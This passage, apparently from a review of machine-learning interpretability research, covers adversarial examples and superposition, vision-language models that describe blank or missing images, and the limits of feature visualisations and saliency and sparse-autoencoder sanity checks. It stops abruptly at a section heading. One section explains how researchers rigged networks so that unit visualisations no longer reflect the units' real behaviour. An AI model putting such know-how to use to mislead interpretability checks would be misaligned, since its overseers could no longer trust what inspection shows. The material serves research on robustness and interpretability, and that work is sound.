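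Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that work on one network but don't transfer to others trained in the same way. Crawford and colleagues repeated this by requiring the attack to fool one network while an ensemble of others kept the original label. Networks trained on these examples reached only 11.3 per cent accuracy with random labels and 7.8 per cent with fixed ones, so they learned nothing useful from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

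Crawford and colleagues then estimated how common these "adversarial bugs" are. For each successful attack on a CIFAR-10 network, they measured how much the perturbation changed the average output of four other networks with the same design. They divided this by the usual difference in that output between real images of the two categories. A value near 1 means the perturbation affects the other networks about as much as a real change of category would, and a value near 0 means the attack exploits a peculiarity of the attacked network.

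| Largest change per pixel | Attacks with a value below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Very small attacks thus mostly exploited peculiarities of individual networks, while larger ones nearly always changed features that the networks shared. Whether adversarial examples exploit bugs or features therefore depends on the size of the attack, even for one network. The measure assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same useful features, and Crawford and colleagues note that this won't hold for every design or data set.

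The peculiarities were also fragile. Flipping, cropping, slightly rotating and recolouring the image restored the original label in 85.7 per cent of the attacks designed not to transfer, compared with 4.5 per cent of ordinary attacks.

An adversarial perturbation can look meaningless even if it is part of something people would recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that normally occur together with robust ones. Such a pattern has no visible meaning on its own, just as a few pixels cut from a picture of fur no longer look like fur. If so, the perturbation is similar to an overinterpreted scrap of an image, except that the attacker has added the evidence to a picture of something else.

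### Interference between features in superposition

The evidence could also arise from how a network stores its features. A layer with d units can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. Networks often represent more than d features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, the final layer of the ImageNet classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 categories from 512 activations.

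Let h be the list of activations in a layer, made up of features with strengths a_i along directions v_i of length 1. To read feature j, the network takes the dot product of h with v_j:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the strength of feature j. The sum is interference from other features, and it can be large even when a_j is zero. Suppose a "bird" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features. If an attacker raises each of these by 0.1, each adds 0.01 to the bird reading, which reaches 0.5 even though the bird feature is absent. If the 50 changes have random signs, the typical reading is only 0.07. Coordinated and random changes differ in the same way in the linear account, where the changes are to pixels instead of features.

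On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so interference stays small. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) adds that a network can learn negative biases that cancel small spurious activations. But an attacker can coordinate many features so that their sum exceeds the bias, and the resulting activations can interfere again in the next layer.

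### The toy task and what it tests

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task in which they knew every feature. The input holds one or more numbers for each of k categories, and the correct answer is the category with the largest total. Many of the numbers are zero, and the rest lie between 0 and 1. A network with two linear layers compresses the input into m dimensions, fewer than k, and then computes one logit per category. After each attack, they recomputed the totals and counted the attack only if the correct answer was unchanged.

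In this network, the best perturbation for changing the answer from category s to category t is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

where W_e is the table of weights that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the two categories. If a third category overlaps with w_t − w_s, the attack also changes the inputs for that category, in proportion to the overlap. This is why a perturbation can alter features that seem to have nothing to do with either label.

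The attacks that PGD found agreed closely with this formula. Their average cosine similarity with the predicted perturbation (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) was 0.97 with 6 categories in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 categories in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 categories in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored zero. The agreement is not very surprising, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows a gradient. It would also hold in a linear network without superposition.

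The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, it represented the categories at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed at every size tested. With a fixed number of dimensions, resistance to attack fell steadily as the number of categories rose. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one category to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other categories did not change its inputs.

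The toy task may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to be active together, trained networks from different random starting weights, and tested attacks made for one network on another.

| Inputs active together | Arrangement of features across networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varied widely | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
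| Neighbours in a ring of categories | Nearly identical | 98% |

Features that are often active together interfere more often, so training tends to arrange them in ways that reduce the interference. When the correlations are strong, few such arrangements exist, and networks that learn the same one share the same weaknesses. This is one explanation for transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by the brittle features that networks learn from the same data. The two explanations are compatible, because in both the shared weaknesses come from patterns in the training data.

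### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify small photographs from four collections, inserting a narrow layer before the final one. For each successful attack, they calculated how strongly the perturbation pushed each category's logit. For every category except the source and target, they compared this value with the overlap between the category's direction and w_t − w_s. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". The table shows the average correlation.

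| Training images | One dimension per five categories | One dimension per category |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The correlation was thus strongest where the network had the fewest dimensions. This is partly a mathematical effect, because both sets of values depend on the same category directions. With only two dimensions for ten categories, almost any move towards the target also changes the other logits predictably. The narrowest CIFAR-10 network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7 per cent accuracy compared with 89.3 per cent for the widest.

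Even without an artificial bottleneck, stronger weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions that a CIFAR-10 network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations describe the shape of successful attacks but don't measure how much of a classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition.

Gorton and Lewis's preprint from August 2025 tests the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition, and attacks of a fixed relative size then generally did more damage, although vulnerability dipped at the point where features formed pairs with opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the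 average interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the adversarially trained one.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly, and could not change it to observe the effect on attacks. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few active features at a time, on ResNet18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks better. This would be expected if those networks had less superposition, but adversarial training may also have made their activations simpler in other ways.

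Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, whereas Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that it is sufficient, not necessary, and that attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change. The linear classifier for 3s and 7s supports Stevinson and colleagues' conclusion, because it has only two categories to separate and still misclassifies nearly every altered digit.

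### From interference to responses on noise

Neither superposition study tested images of pure noise, so we can only infer what their results imply about chance responses. The readout formula applies to any input, so noise that weakly activates many features at once would produce some interference in the readout of an absent feature. This interference could be one source of the weak evidence for a category that classifiers find in noise.

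The same formula suggests that the effect would usually be small. The activations noise produces are uncoordinated, so their contributions tend to cancel, as in the example with a typical reading of 0.07 instead of 0.5. Negative biases would remove much of the rest. The effect could be large if noise consistently activates certain overlapping features, since the interference would then be similar for every noise image. One could test this by comparing false-alarm rates on noise in networks that differ only in how much superposition they have.

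### Chance responses, fooling images, scraps and adversarial examples compared

These four kinds of spurious evidence can lead to the same confident label, but they differ in their origin.

| Case | What changes | Who or what chooses it | Real signal for the reported category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance response to noise | Nothing in the image | A random process | None, apart from textures that resemble the category |
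| Fooling image | The whole image, without a limit | A search for a high score | Sometimes, such as red stitching for "baseball" |
| Overinterpreted scrap | Most pixels disappear, and the rest keep their values | A search for pixels that preserve the answer | Often, though the choice of pixels can exaggerate it |
| Adversarial example | Every pixel may change, within a small limit | An attacker who follows the gradient | Often in larger attacks, seldom in those that exploit one network's peculiarities |

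A classifier that overinterprets a small part of an image can still give the right answer. In an adversarial example, the object is visible, and the evidence for the wrong category competes with strong evidence for the right one.

The cases can also overlap. Goodfellow and colleagues changed noise images with one gradient step, the same method they used to make adversarial examples. The results were fooling images, because the original images contained no object.

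Only chance responses have a false-alarm rate in the ordinary sense, because their images come from a known random process. For the other three, the success rate depends on how hard someone searches. SPOOF's results on the retrained classifiers, for example, depended on the number of trials. A low false-alarm rate on noise is therefore not an estimate of how often a deliberate search would succeed.

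## What do vision-language models report when the image holds no evidence?

An image classifier's scores depend only on the image and the classifier's fixed weights. A vision-language model that answers in text also receives a question, which can make one answer likely before the image has any effect. Asking what type of fracture an X-ray shows implies that there is an X-ray and that it shows a fracture. The model can then report a fracture because of the question and patterns it learned from text, even if the image is blank or missing.

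### How the question can outweigh the image

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G et al., 2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of features, and a projection layer converts these into the form a language model uses for words. The language model processes them with the question and produces the answer one word fragment at a time.

Probability theory shows how an ideal observer would combine the two sources. For a question q with the answer "yes" or "no" and an image v,

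$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid q, v)}{P(\text{no} \mid q, v)} = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid q)}{P(\text{no} \mid q)} \times \frac{P(v \mid \text{yes}, q)}{P(v \mid \text{no}, q)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the expectation from the question alone, and the second is the evidence from the image. Suppose the question makes "yes" nine times as likely as "no", while a blurred picture favours "no" by three to one. The product is 3, so "yes" still has a probability of 75 per cent. A blank image favours neither answer, which leaves "yes" at 90 per cent. Even an ideal observer would therefore give the expected answer if it had to choose. But many models don't report that the image is blank even when they can answer freely.

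Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, attribute this to training. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image, and show that their average training losses differ by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If 90 per cent of the answers to a question are "yes", a model that ignores the image can reach a loss of 0.33, so using the image perfectly can lower the loss by at most 0.33. The maximum reduction is 0.69 when the answers are evenly divided and 0.06 when 99 per cent are "yes". Training on predictable questions therefore does little to teach a model to use the image. In Ahmed and colleagues' account, the training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training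 never penalises a confident answer to one.

### Illusory faces and three controls

Chen and colleagues at Leiden University tested whether a model that labels a face-like object "Human" is responding to the face. They took 4,536 of the photographs collected by Hamilton and colleagues and cut out the face-like region from each. Annotators had seen 3,408 of these faces as something other than human, such as an animal or a cartoon character. The main results concern these 3,408 faces, for which the label "Human" disagrees with the annotators.

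Six models had to classify each image region as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM answered in text. Two versions of CLIP compared the region with a text for each category and chose the category with the closest text. A vision transformer that used no text chose the category whose annotated examples had, on average, the features most similar to the region's. The standard wording defined "human" as "a human face" and "other" as "none of the above".

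For 400 of the non-human faces, Chen and colleagues also tested the shuffled and average-colour versions of the region, plus a crop of the background from the same photograph. They define selectivity for a control c as

$$\Delta_c = p_{\text{region}} - p_c$$

where p is the share of "Human" answers. A positive value means that the model gives this answer more often when the face-like arrangement is present. The table shows the shares with the standard wording, and the last column gives the results for photographs of real faces.

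| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | One colour | Real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 93.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% | 70.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% | – |
| Vision transformer | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% | – |

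LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL labelled similar shares of the regions "Human", but the causes differed. LLaVA-1.5 gave this answer 34 percentage points more often for intact regions than for shuffled ones, and 59 points more often than for patches of one colour, so its answer depended on the arrangement. Qwen2-VL answered "Human" just as often for backgrounds as for the regions, and always did so for patches of one colour. SmolVLM rarely answered "Human", and when it did, the region was nearly always intact.

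Both versions of CLIP labelled shuffled regions "Human" far more often than intact ones. Edges between the tiles can't fully explain this, because strongly blurring the regions had a similar effect.

Face detectors, which unlike the six models can return no detection, provided a reference. RetinaFace found a face in only 1.1 per cent of the labelled regions. YOLOv8 detected a person in 8.6 per cent, but on the 400 photographs it did so about as often for backgrounds as for face-like regions.

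The forced choice doesn't fully explain Qwen2-VL's answers. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 single-colour patches in a few words, it described a person every time. LLaVA-1.5 typically described a wall, and SmolVLM a solid colour. Qwen2-VL gave the same description, a person standing in a room, when it received no image.

### How rewording the categories changed the results

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two other wordings. One gave only the category names. The other broadened "human" to include human-like face patterns and, for the three models that answer in text, added that the crop might contain a face-like pattern. In each cell below, the first number is the share of "Human" answers for face-like regions and the second is the share for patches of one colour.

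| Model | Names only | Standard wording | Broader wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11% / 12% | 59% / 0% | 96% / 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 9% / 0% | 51% / 100% | 81% / 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 23% / 43% | 19% / 31% | 8% / 4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 59% / 88% | 44% / 87% | 17% / 28% |

LLaVA-1.5 distinguished faces from empty patches only with the standard wording. A broader category can justify more "Human" answers for face-like regions, but not for a patch with no structure.

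How often CLIP chose "other" depended heavily on how that category was described. The smaller CLIP model assigned only 0.5 per cent of shuffled regions to "None of the above", because the phrase doesn't describe anything an image could resemble. Chen and colleagues then gave each category four texts and described "other" with phrases such as "household objects without a face". With these texts, the same model assigned 62 per cent of shuffled regions and 98 per cent of one-colour patches to "other". Both CLIP models also labelled intact regions "Human" more often than they did any of the three controls. A "none of these" category therefore helps CLIP only if its text describes something that empty or meaningless images can match.

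A small test without images suggests that Qwen2-VL's default answer depends on the prompt's wording. Given only the category names, the model chose whichever was listed last. With the standard wording, it answered "human" even when Chen and colleagues moved that category to the end. The word "face" in the definitions may favour this answer, since captions mostly use it for people's faces. CLIP's text features show a similar association. In the larger model, "a face" is closer to "a human face" (similarity 0.915) than to "an animal face" (0.869).

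These results concern small models, mostly from 2024 or earlier. The three that answer in text have about two to seven billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues ran all the experiments on a laptop. The exact rates also depend on the five categories offered, as the rewording shows. The study shows that similar answers can have different causes, but not how often current models make these errors.

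### Missing images in larger models

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking them 200 questions about images that were not attached. The questions covered 20 subjects, including X-rays, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. An answer counted as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

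The models gave such answers more than 60 per cent of the time on average. For most of them, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent when the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The invented details were specific but inconsistent. GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle for the same missing microscope slide. Gemini 3 Pro answered 98 when asked to estimate the size of a crowd.

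The same models acknowledged the missing image more often in the companies' chat applications than through programming interfaces. This difference disappeared when the prompt included a statement that there was one attachment.

The mirage rate may be too high, because GPT-5 judged the answers and any answer without a warning counted as a mirage, even if it described no visual detail. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same judging method to their own data, with a smaller model as the judge, and human annotators confirmed only about half of the errors it flagged. However, their test also included wrong images, where a correct description of the image shown could count as an error.

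Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin photograph, electrocardiogram, brain scan, chest X-ray or pathology slide that the prompt said was attached but was missing. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total. The diseases included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The false claim of an attachment makes this a harsh test, but a failed upload could create the same situation in practice.

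### What correct answers without images show

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard collections of image questions with the images removed. The models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy. These figures can overstate how much of the necessary information the text contained, because some answers are correct by chance. On MMMU-Pro, a collection of academic questions, GPT-5.1 answered 48 per cent correctly without images and 76 per cent with them, so it kept 63 per cent of its accuracy. Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, and GPT-5.1 kept 45 per cent of its accuracy above that level.

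Chance matters even more when a study combines several models' answers. Ahmed and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4,751 questions without images. At least one model answered correctly on 61 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, but at least one of five independent random guessers would have been correct on 70 per cent. GPT-5.5 returned an empty answer 79 per cent of the time, so this test is weak evidence of how often it invents an image.

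Asadi and colleagues found stronger evidence that a model can infer answers from the text of the questions alone. They trained a model with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed the large vision-language models and scored on average more than 10 per cent better than radiologists. A high score on such a collection therefore doesn't prove that a model uses the images.

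GPT-5.1 generally became less accurate when the prompt stated that the image was missing and instructed it to guess. Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that the model operates differently when it assumes an image is present, but they didn't examine its internal workings.

### Blank and unrelated images

Ahmed and colleagues asked each of 1,000 questions four times, with the correct image, a black image, an unrelated image from the same field, and one from another field. The fields included chest X-rays, pathology, documents and video frames. In 45 to 88 per cent of cases, ten open models answered as if a black or unrelated image supported the question. Human annotators confirmed only about 60 per cent of the errors in an audited sample, so the true rates are probably lower.

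Larger models made fewer errors, but still made many. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the error rate fell from 45 per cent with 7 billion parameters to 28 per cent with 72 billion.

To test their explanation, Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on different sets of examples, with refusal as the target response to black and unrelated images. The table shows how often each version answered when it should have refused on a separate set of 500 questions, and how often it refused when the image was correct.

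| Further training | Black image | Unrelated, same field | Unrelated, other field | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Correct and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |
| Correct, black and unrelated images | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Training only on correct images made the errors almost universal, which fits the explanation that ordinary training doesn't reward refusals. Adding black images solved the problem only for black images. The model had learned to recognise one kind of empty input, much as classifiers did when researchers retrained them with a category for fooling images. The most complete training worked best, but it made the model refuse more than a fifth of the questions it should have answered.

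Without further training, the model made more errors on black images than on unrelated ones. An unrelated photograph contains evidence against the question's premise, such as a street instead of a lung, while a black image shows nothing else the model could report.

Models don't always respond the same way to a blank image and a missing image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black image for its "no image" condition because some models don't accept a question without an image. In the Leiden study, Qwen2-VL gave the same description with a blank image as with no image. But in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), which tested models on control decisions, SmolVLM's decisions matched its normal ones 90 per cent of the time with blank images and 10 per cent of the time with text alone. Its decisions depended on whether there was an image, but hardly on what the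 image contained. SmolVLM had described plain patches correctly in the Leiden study, so good performance on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

The same study tested Kimi K3, a more recent model. Its decisions matched its normal decisions 23 per cent of the time on blank images and 19 per cent of the time on noise. These figures are hard to interpret because Kimi K3 also gave different answers to the same image 79 per cent of the time. None of these studies tested the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of October 2026.

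### False "yes" answers about objects

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), introduced by Li and colleagues in 2023, measures a related error on ordinary photographs. Each question is whether a named object is in the image, and half of the objects are absent. In the hardest version, called adversarial, the absent objects often appear with the photographed ones in other images. For a photograph of a table with plates and glasses but no fork, the question might be whether there is a fork. A model that relies on which objects usually occur together will answer "yes".

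Accuracy alone can hide this tendency. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, a model that answers "yes" for 95 per cent of the present objects and 25 per cent of the absent ones has an accuracy of 85 per cent. A model with rates of 85 and 15 per cent has the same accuracy but makes fewer false detections.

It is unclear how the leading models of 2026 score on POPE. In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) enlarged parts of the image that the model may have neglected and asked about them again. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the adversarial questions by 4.7 percentage points, so the unmodified model got at least 4.7 per cent of them wrong. But POPE uses photographs full of real objects, so a good score doesn't show how a model responds to an empty image.

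### Do these errors amplify visual evidence or replace it?

If an error comes from amplifying weak visual evidence, it should become less common when that evidence is removed. LLaVA-1.5's "Human" answers with the standard wording are consistent with amplification, since the regions did contain a face-like arrangement. Descriptions of missing images and Qwen2-VL's answers on one-colour patches are not, because they came from expectations based on language, with no visual evidence to amplify.

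The causes of errors are harder to separate on ordinary photographs. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in a missing word in a caption. In one example, the missing word is the game that some women are playing on the beach. The text suggests volleyball, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. A model that answers "volleyball" may be influenced by the text, the men's game, or both.

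Fang and colleagues compared cases in which the image corrected a wrong guess from the text with cases in which the wrong guess remained, then asked separate questions about the same photographs. In the uncorrected cases, Gemma 3 4B confirmed 93 per cent of the time that the right activity was in the image, but rejected the wrong combination, such as women playing volleyball, only 16 per cent of the time. In the corrected cases, the figures were 99 and 60 per cent.

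Fang and colleagues conclude that language expectations can override visual evidence the model has already recognised. However, the correct answer was always "yes" for the first kind of question and "no" for the second, so a general tendency to answer "yes", as measured by POPE, could produce much of the same pattern. Their other result avoids this problem. Across 2,839 captions and five models, a stronger preference for the wrong word from the text alone was associated with fewer correct answers when the image was present.

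Kogilathota and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations, before it produced a word, whether its answer would contain invented content. Across eight models, classifiers using activations that combined the image and the question had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.69 for those using image features alone. The question therefore seems to matter, but this comparison can't show that the models relied on it instead of the image. The 10,000 examples came from six collections of different difficulty, and the classifiers may only have identified which type of question the model was answering.

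Asadi and colleagues suspect that the process behind models' answers about missing images also operates when an image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) examines this possibility using internal activations. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the paper proposes two mechanisms. One is bias from the text, and the other is spurious internal images, meaning the model may represent visual content it never received.

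The clearest cases, in which the image is blank or missing, are thus replacements, while errors on real photographs can combine both processes. A better image encoder might reduce errors like LLaVA-1.5's, but it would do little to correct answers that the model also gives without an image.

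## What can a picture of a learned feature show about what the network has learned?

A feature visualisation is an image optimised to strongly activate a chosen unit or category in a network. It shows only that one particular pattern has this effect. If the image for a unit looks like a dog's head, someone who concludes that the unit detects dogs' heads may be overinterpreting it. The unit may respond equally well to things that look nothing like a dog, and the pattern may play little part in how the network classifies ordinary photographs.

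### What the strongest image leaves open

Even for a linear detector, the highest-scoring image shows only the sign of each weight, not its size. The nine-pixel bar template has weights of 2 in the middle column and −1 at the sides, and pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A lopsided template has the same side weights, but its middle weights are 5.8, 0.1 and 0.1 from top to bottom. Both templates give their highest score, 6, to a white bar on black, and their lowest, −6, to a black bar on white. If the top pixel of the white bar turns black, the original template's score falls to 4, while the lopsided template's falls to 0.2. The lopsided template's response to the bar depends almost entirely on that one pixel, but its highest-scoring image is the same as the original template's.

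Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved a general version in *Don't trust your eyes*. Suppose someone knows which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly. If they guess the midpoint of the two activations for every other image, they will be wrong by at most half the difference between them. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule and any unit, there is another function with the same two images and activations on which the rule is wrong by at least that much for some image. This holds for neural networks in general, and similar results hold for several much simpler kinds of function.

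The theorem rules out a guarantee that pictures of units in trained networks are informative. They could still be informative most of the time, but only experiments can settle whether they are.

### The dumbbell that came with an arm

In their 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues showed images they had optimised for the category "dumbbell". The images contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. The researchers concluded that the network had not fully learned what is essential to a dumbbell. They suggested that its training photographs may never have shown one without an arm holding it, and that visualisation can help correct such mistakes.

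The images do support part of this. The shape of the arm must have come from the network, since the constraints on the optimisation contained no arms. The arm also probably raised the dumbbell score, although overlapping features can add things that contribute little. But an arm that raises the score may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the label. Suppose that a dumbbell and an arm each add a fixed amount to the score, and that a network reports a dumbbell when the total exceeds 5. In all four networks below, the strongest image shows a dumbbell with an arm:

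| Network | Score from dumbbell | Score from arm | Dumbbell without arm | Arm without dumbbell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | Reported | Not reported |
| B | 4 | 4 | Missed | Not reported |
| C | 4 | 6 | Missed | Falsely reported |
| D | 6 | 6 | Reported | Falsely reported |

Network A makes no mistakes on these images. Photographs of dumbbells without arms, such as dumbbells on a rack, are needed to tell it from the others. If the network misses many more of these than of dumbbells that someone is holding, it depends on the arm. Photographs of arms without dumbbells would test for spurious detections, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with bird feeders without hummingbirds. Mordvintsev and colleagues report neither test.

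Covering the arm in photographs of held dumbbells would be less informative. Network D would still label the photographs "dumbbell" because the dumbbell alone is enough, and one might wrongly conclude that an arm can't trigger the label.

The suggested cause needs its own check, such as looking through the training photographs for dumbbells without arms. Comparing networks can also help. Neuhaus and colleagues found that harmful features identified in one classifier also triggered the same labels in more accurate ones, and concluded that the design of the training set was mainly responsible.

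### Pictures that have nothing to do with a unit's behaviour

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which a unit's picture is unrelated to its response to photographs. They started with Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and added a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut. This unit relies on an extra classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the visualisation process. If F and D are the activations of the existing feather and doughnut units and k is a very large constant, the new unit computes

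$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E))$$

On a photograph, E is 1, so the doughnut term is zero and A equals F. During the optimisation, E is 0, so the feather term is zero and A equals D. The extra classifier was right 99.49 per cent of the time, so Geirhos and colleagues could replace the pictures of all the last-layer units while lowering ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

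A second method, which needs no extra classifier, relies on the fact that optimised images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added components whose biases are so negative that they output zero on photographs and switch on only at these extreme activations. The optimised images for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy didn't change.

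Both methods require someone to deliberately alter the network, so they don't show that ordinary visualisations are misleading. To test whether they are, Geirhos and colleagues fed optimised images for each category into an unaltered Inception-V1 and recorded which units they activated in every layer. They compared these activations with those from photographs, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of aeroplanes as to photographs of cats.

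Optimised images have unusual textures, so low similarity in the earliest layers is not surprising. Geirhos and colleagues consider low similarity more serious in the later layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. In their view, the network processes optimised images differently from photographs on the way to a high score, so these images don't explain how it processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested only category pictures from one network, made with one visualisation method.

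### Explanations of networks with random weights

Another check is to apply the same method to a network with random weights. If the explanation looks just as convincing there, it isn't evidence of anything the original network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this control to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient of a category's score. They randomised the weights of several networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. The gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that highlights influential regions using the last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards through the ReLU units, hardly changed even when all the weights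 were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which has no learned weights.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the image gave a less clear result. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many layers, but the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map. The outline came largely from the photograph, because the multiplication copies its structure into the map. A person judging by eye could easily have mistaken the map for a valid explanation.

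Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, although the networks could not have learned any real connection between digits and labels.

Researchers disagree about how far these failures generalise. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that researchers should remove confounding factors from the comparison before attributing a result to the saliency method. On tasks designed to do this, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. A method's failure on the original test may therefore be partly due to the task. But a map that stays the same when the weights change can't help anyone debug them.

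Randomised networks pose a similar problem for the features that sparse autoencoders find in a network's activations. Researchers often measure how interpretable a feature is by having a language model describe the text that activates it. They then test how well a model can use that description to recognise which words activate the feature.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated interpretability scores for trained language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with scores for the same models with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. They fell to about chance in a control that replaced each word with fresh random numbers every time it occurred.

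A possible explanation for the control's result is that even a network with random weights gives the same word similar activations each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. A description such as "responds to the word *river*" may then be correct, but it describes structure that was already in the input. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had missed. In the trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random models mostly responded to one word or a few. They therefore don't claim that autoencoders miss everything a network learns in training.

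In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or let its feature directions move only slightly from a random start.

| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
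| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing a chosen fact in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Letting the directions change "slightly" still leaves room for learning. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. The versions with completely fixed parts are stricter controls.

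Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation. The fourth found 43 per cent. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the data.

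### The dead salmon

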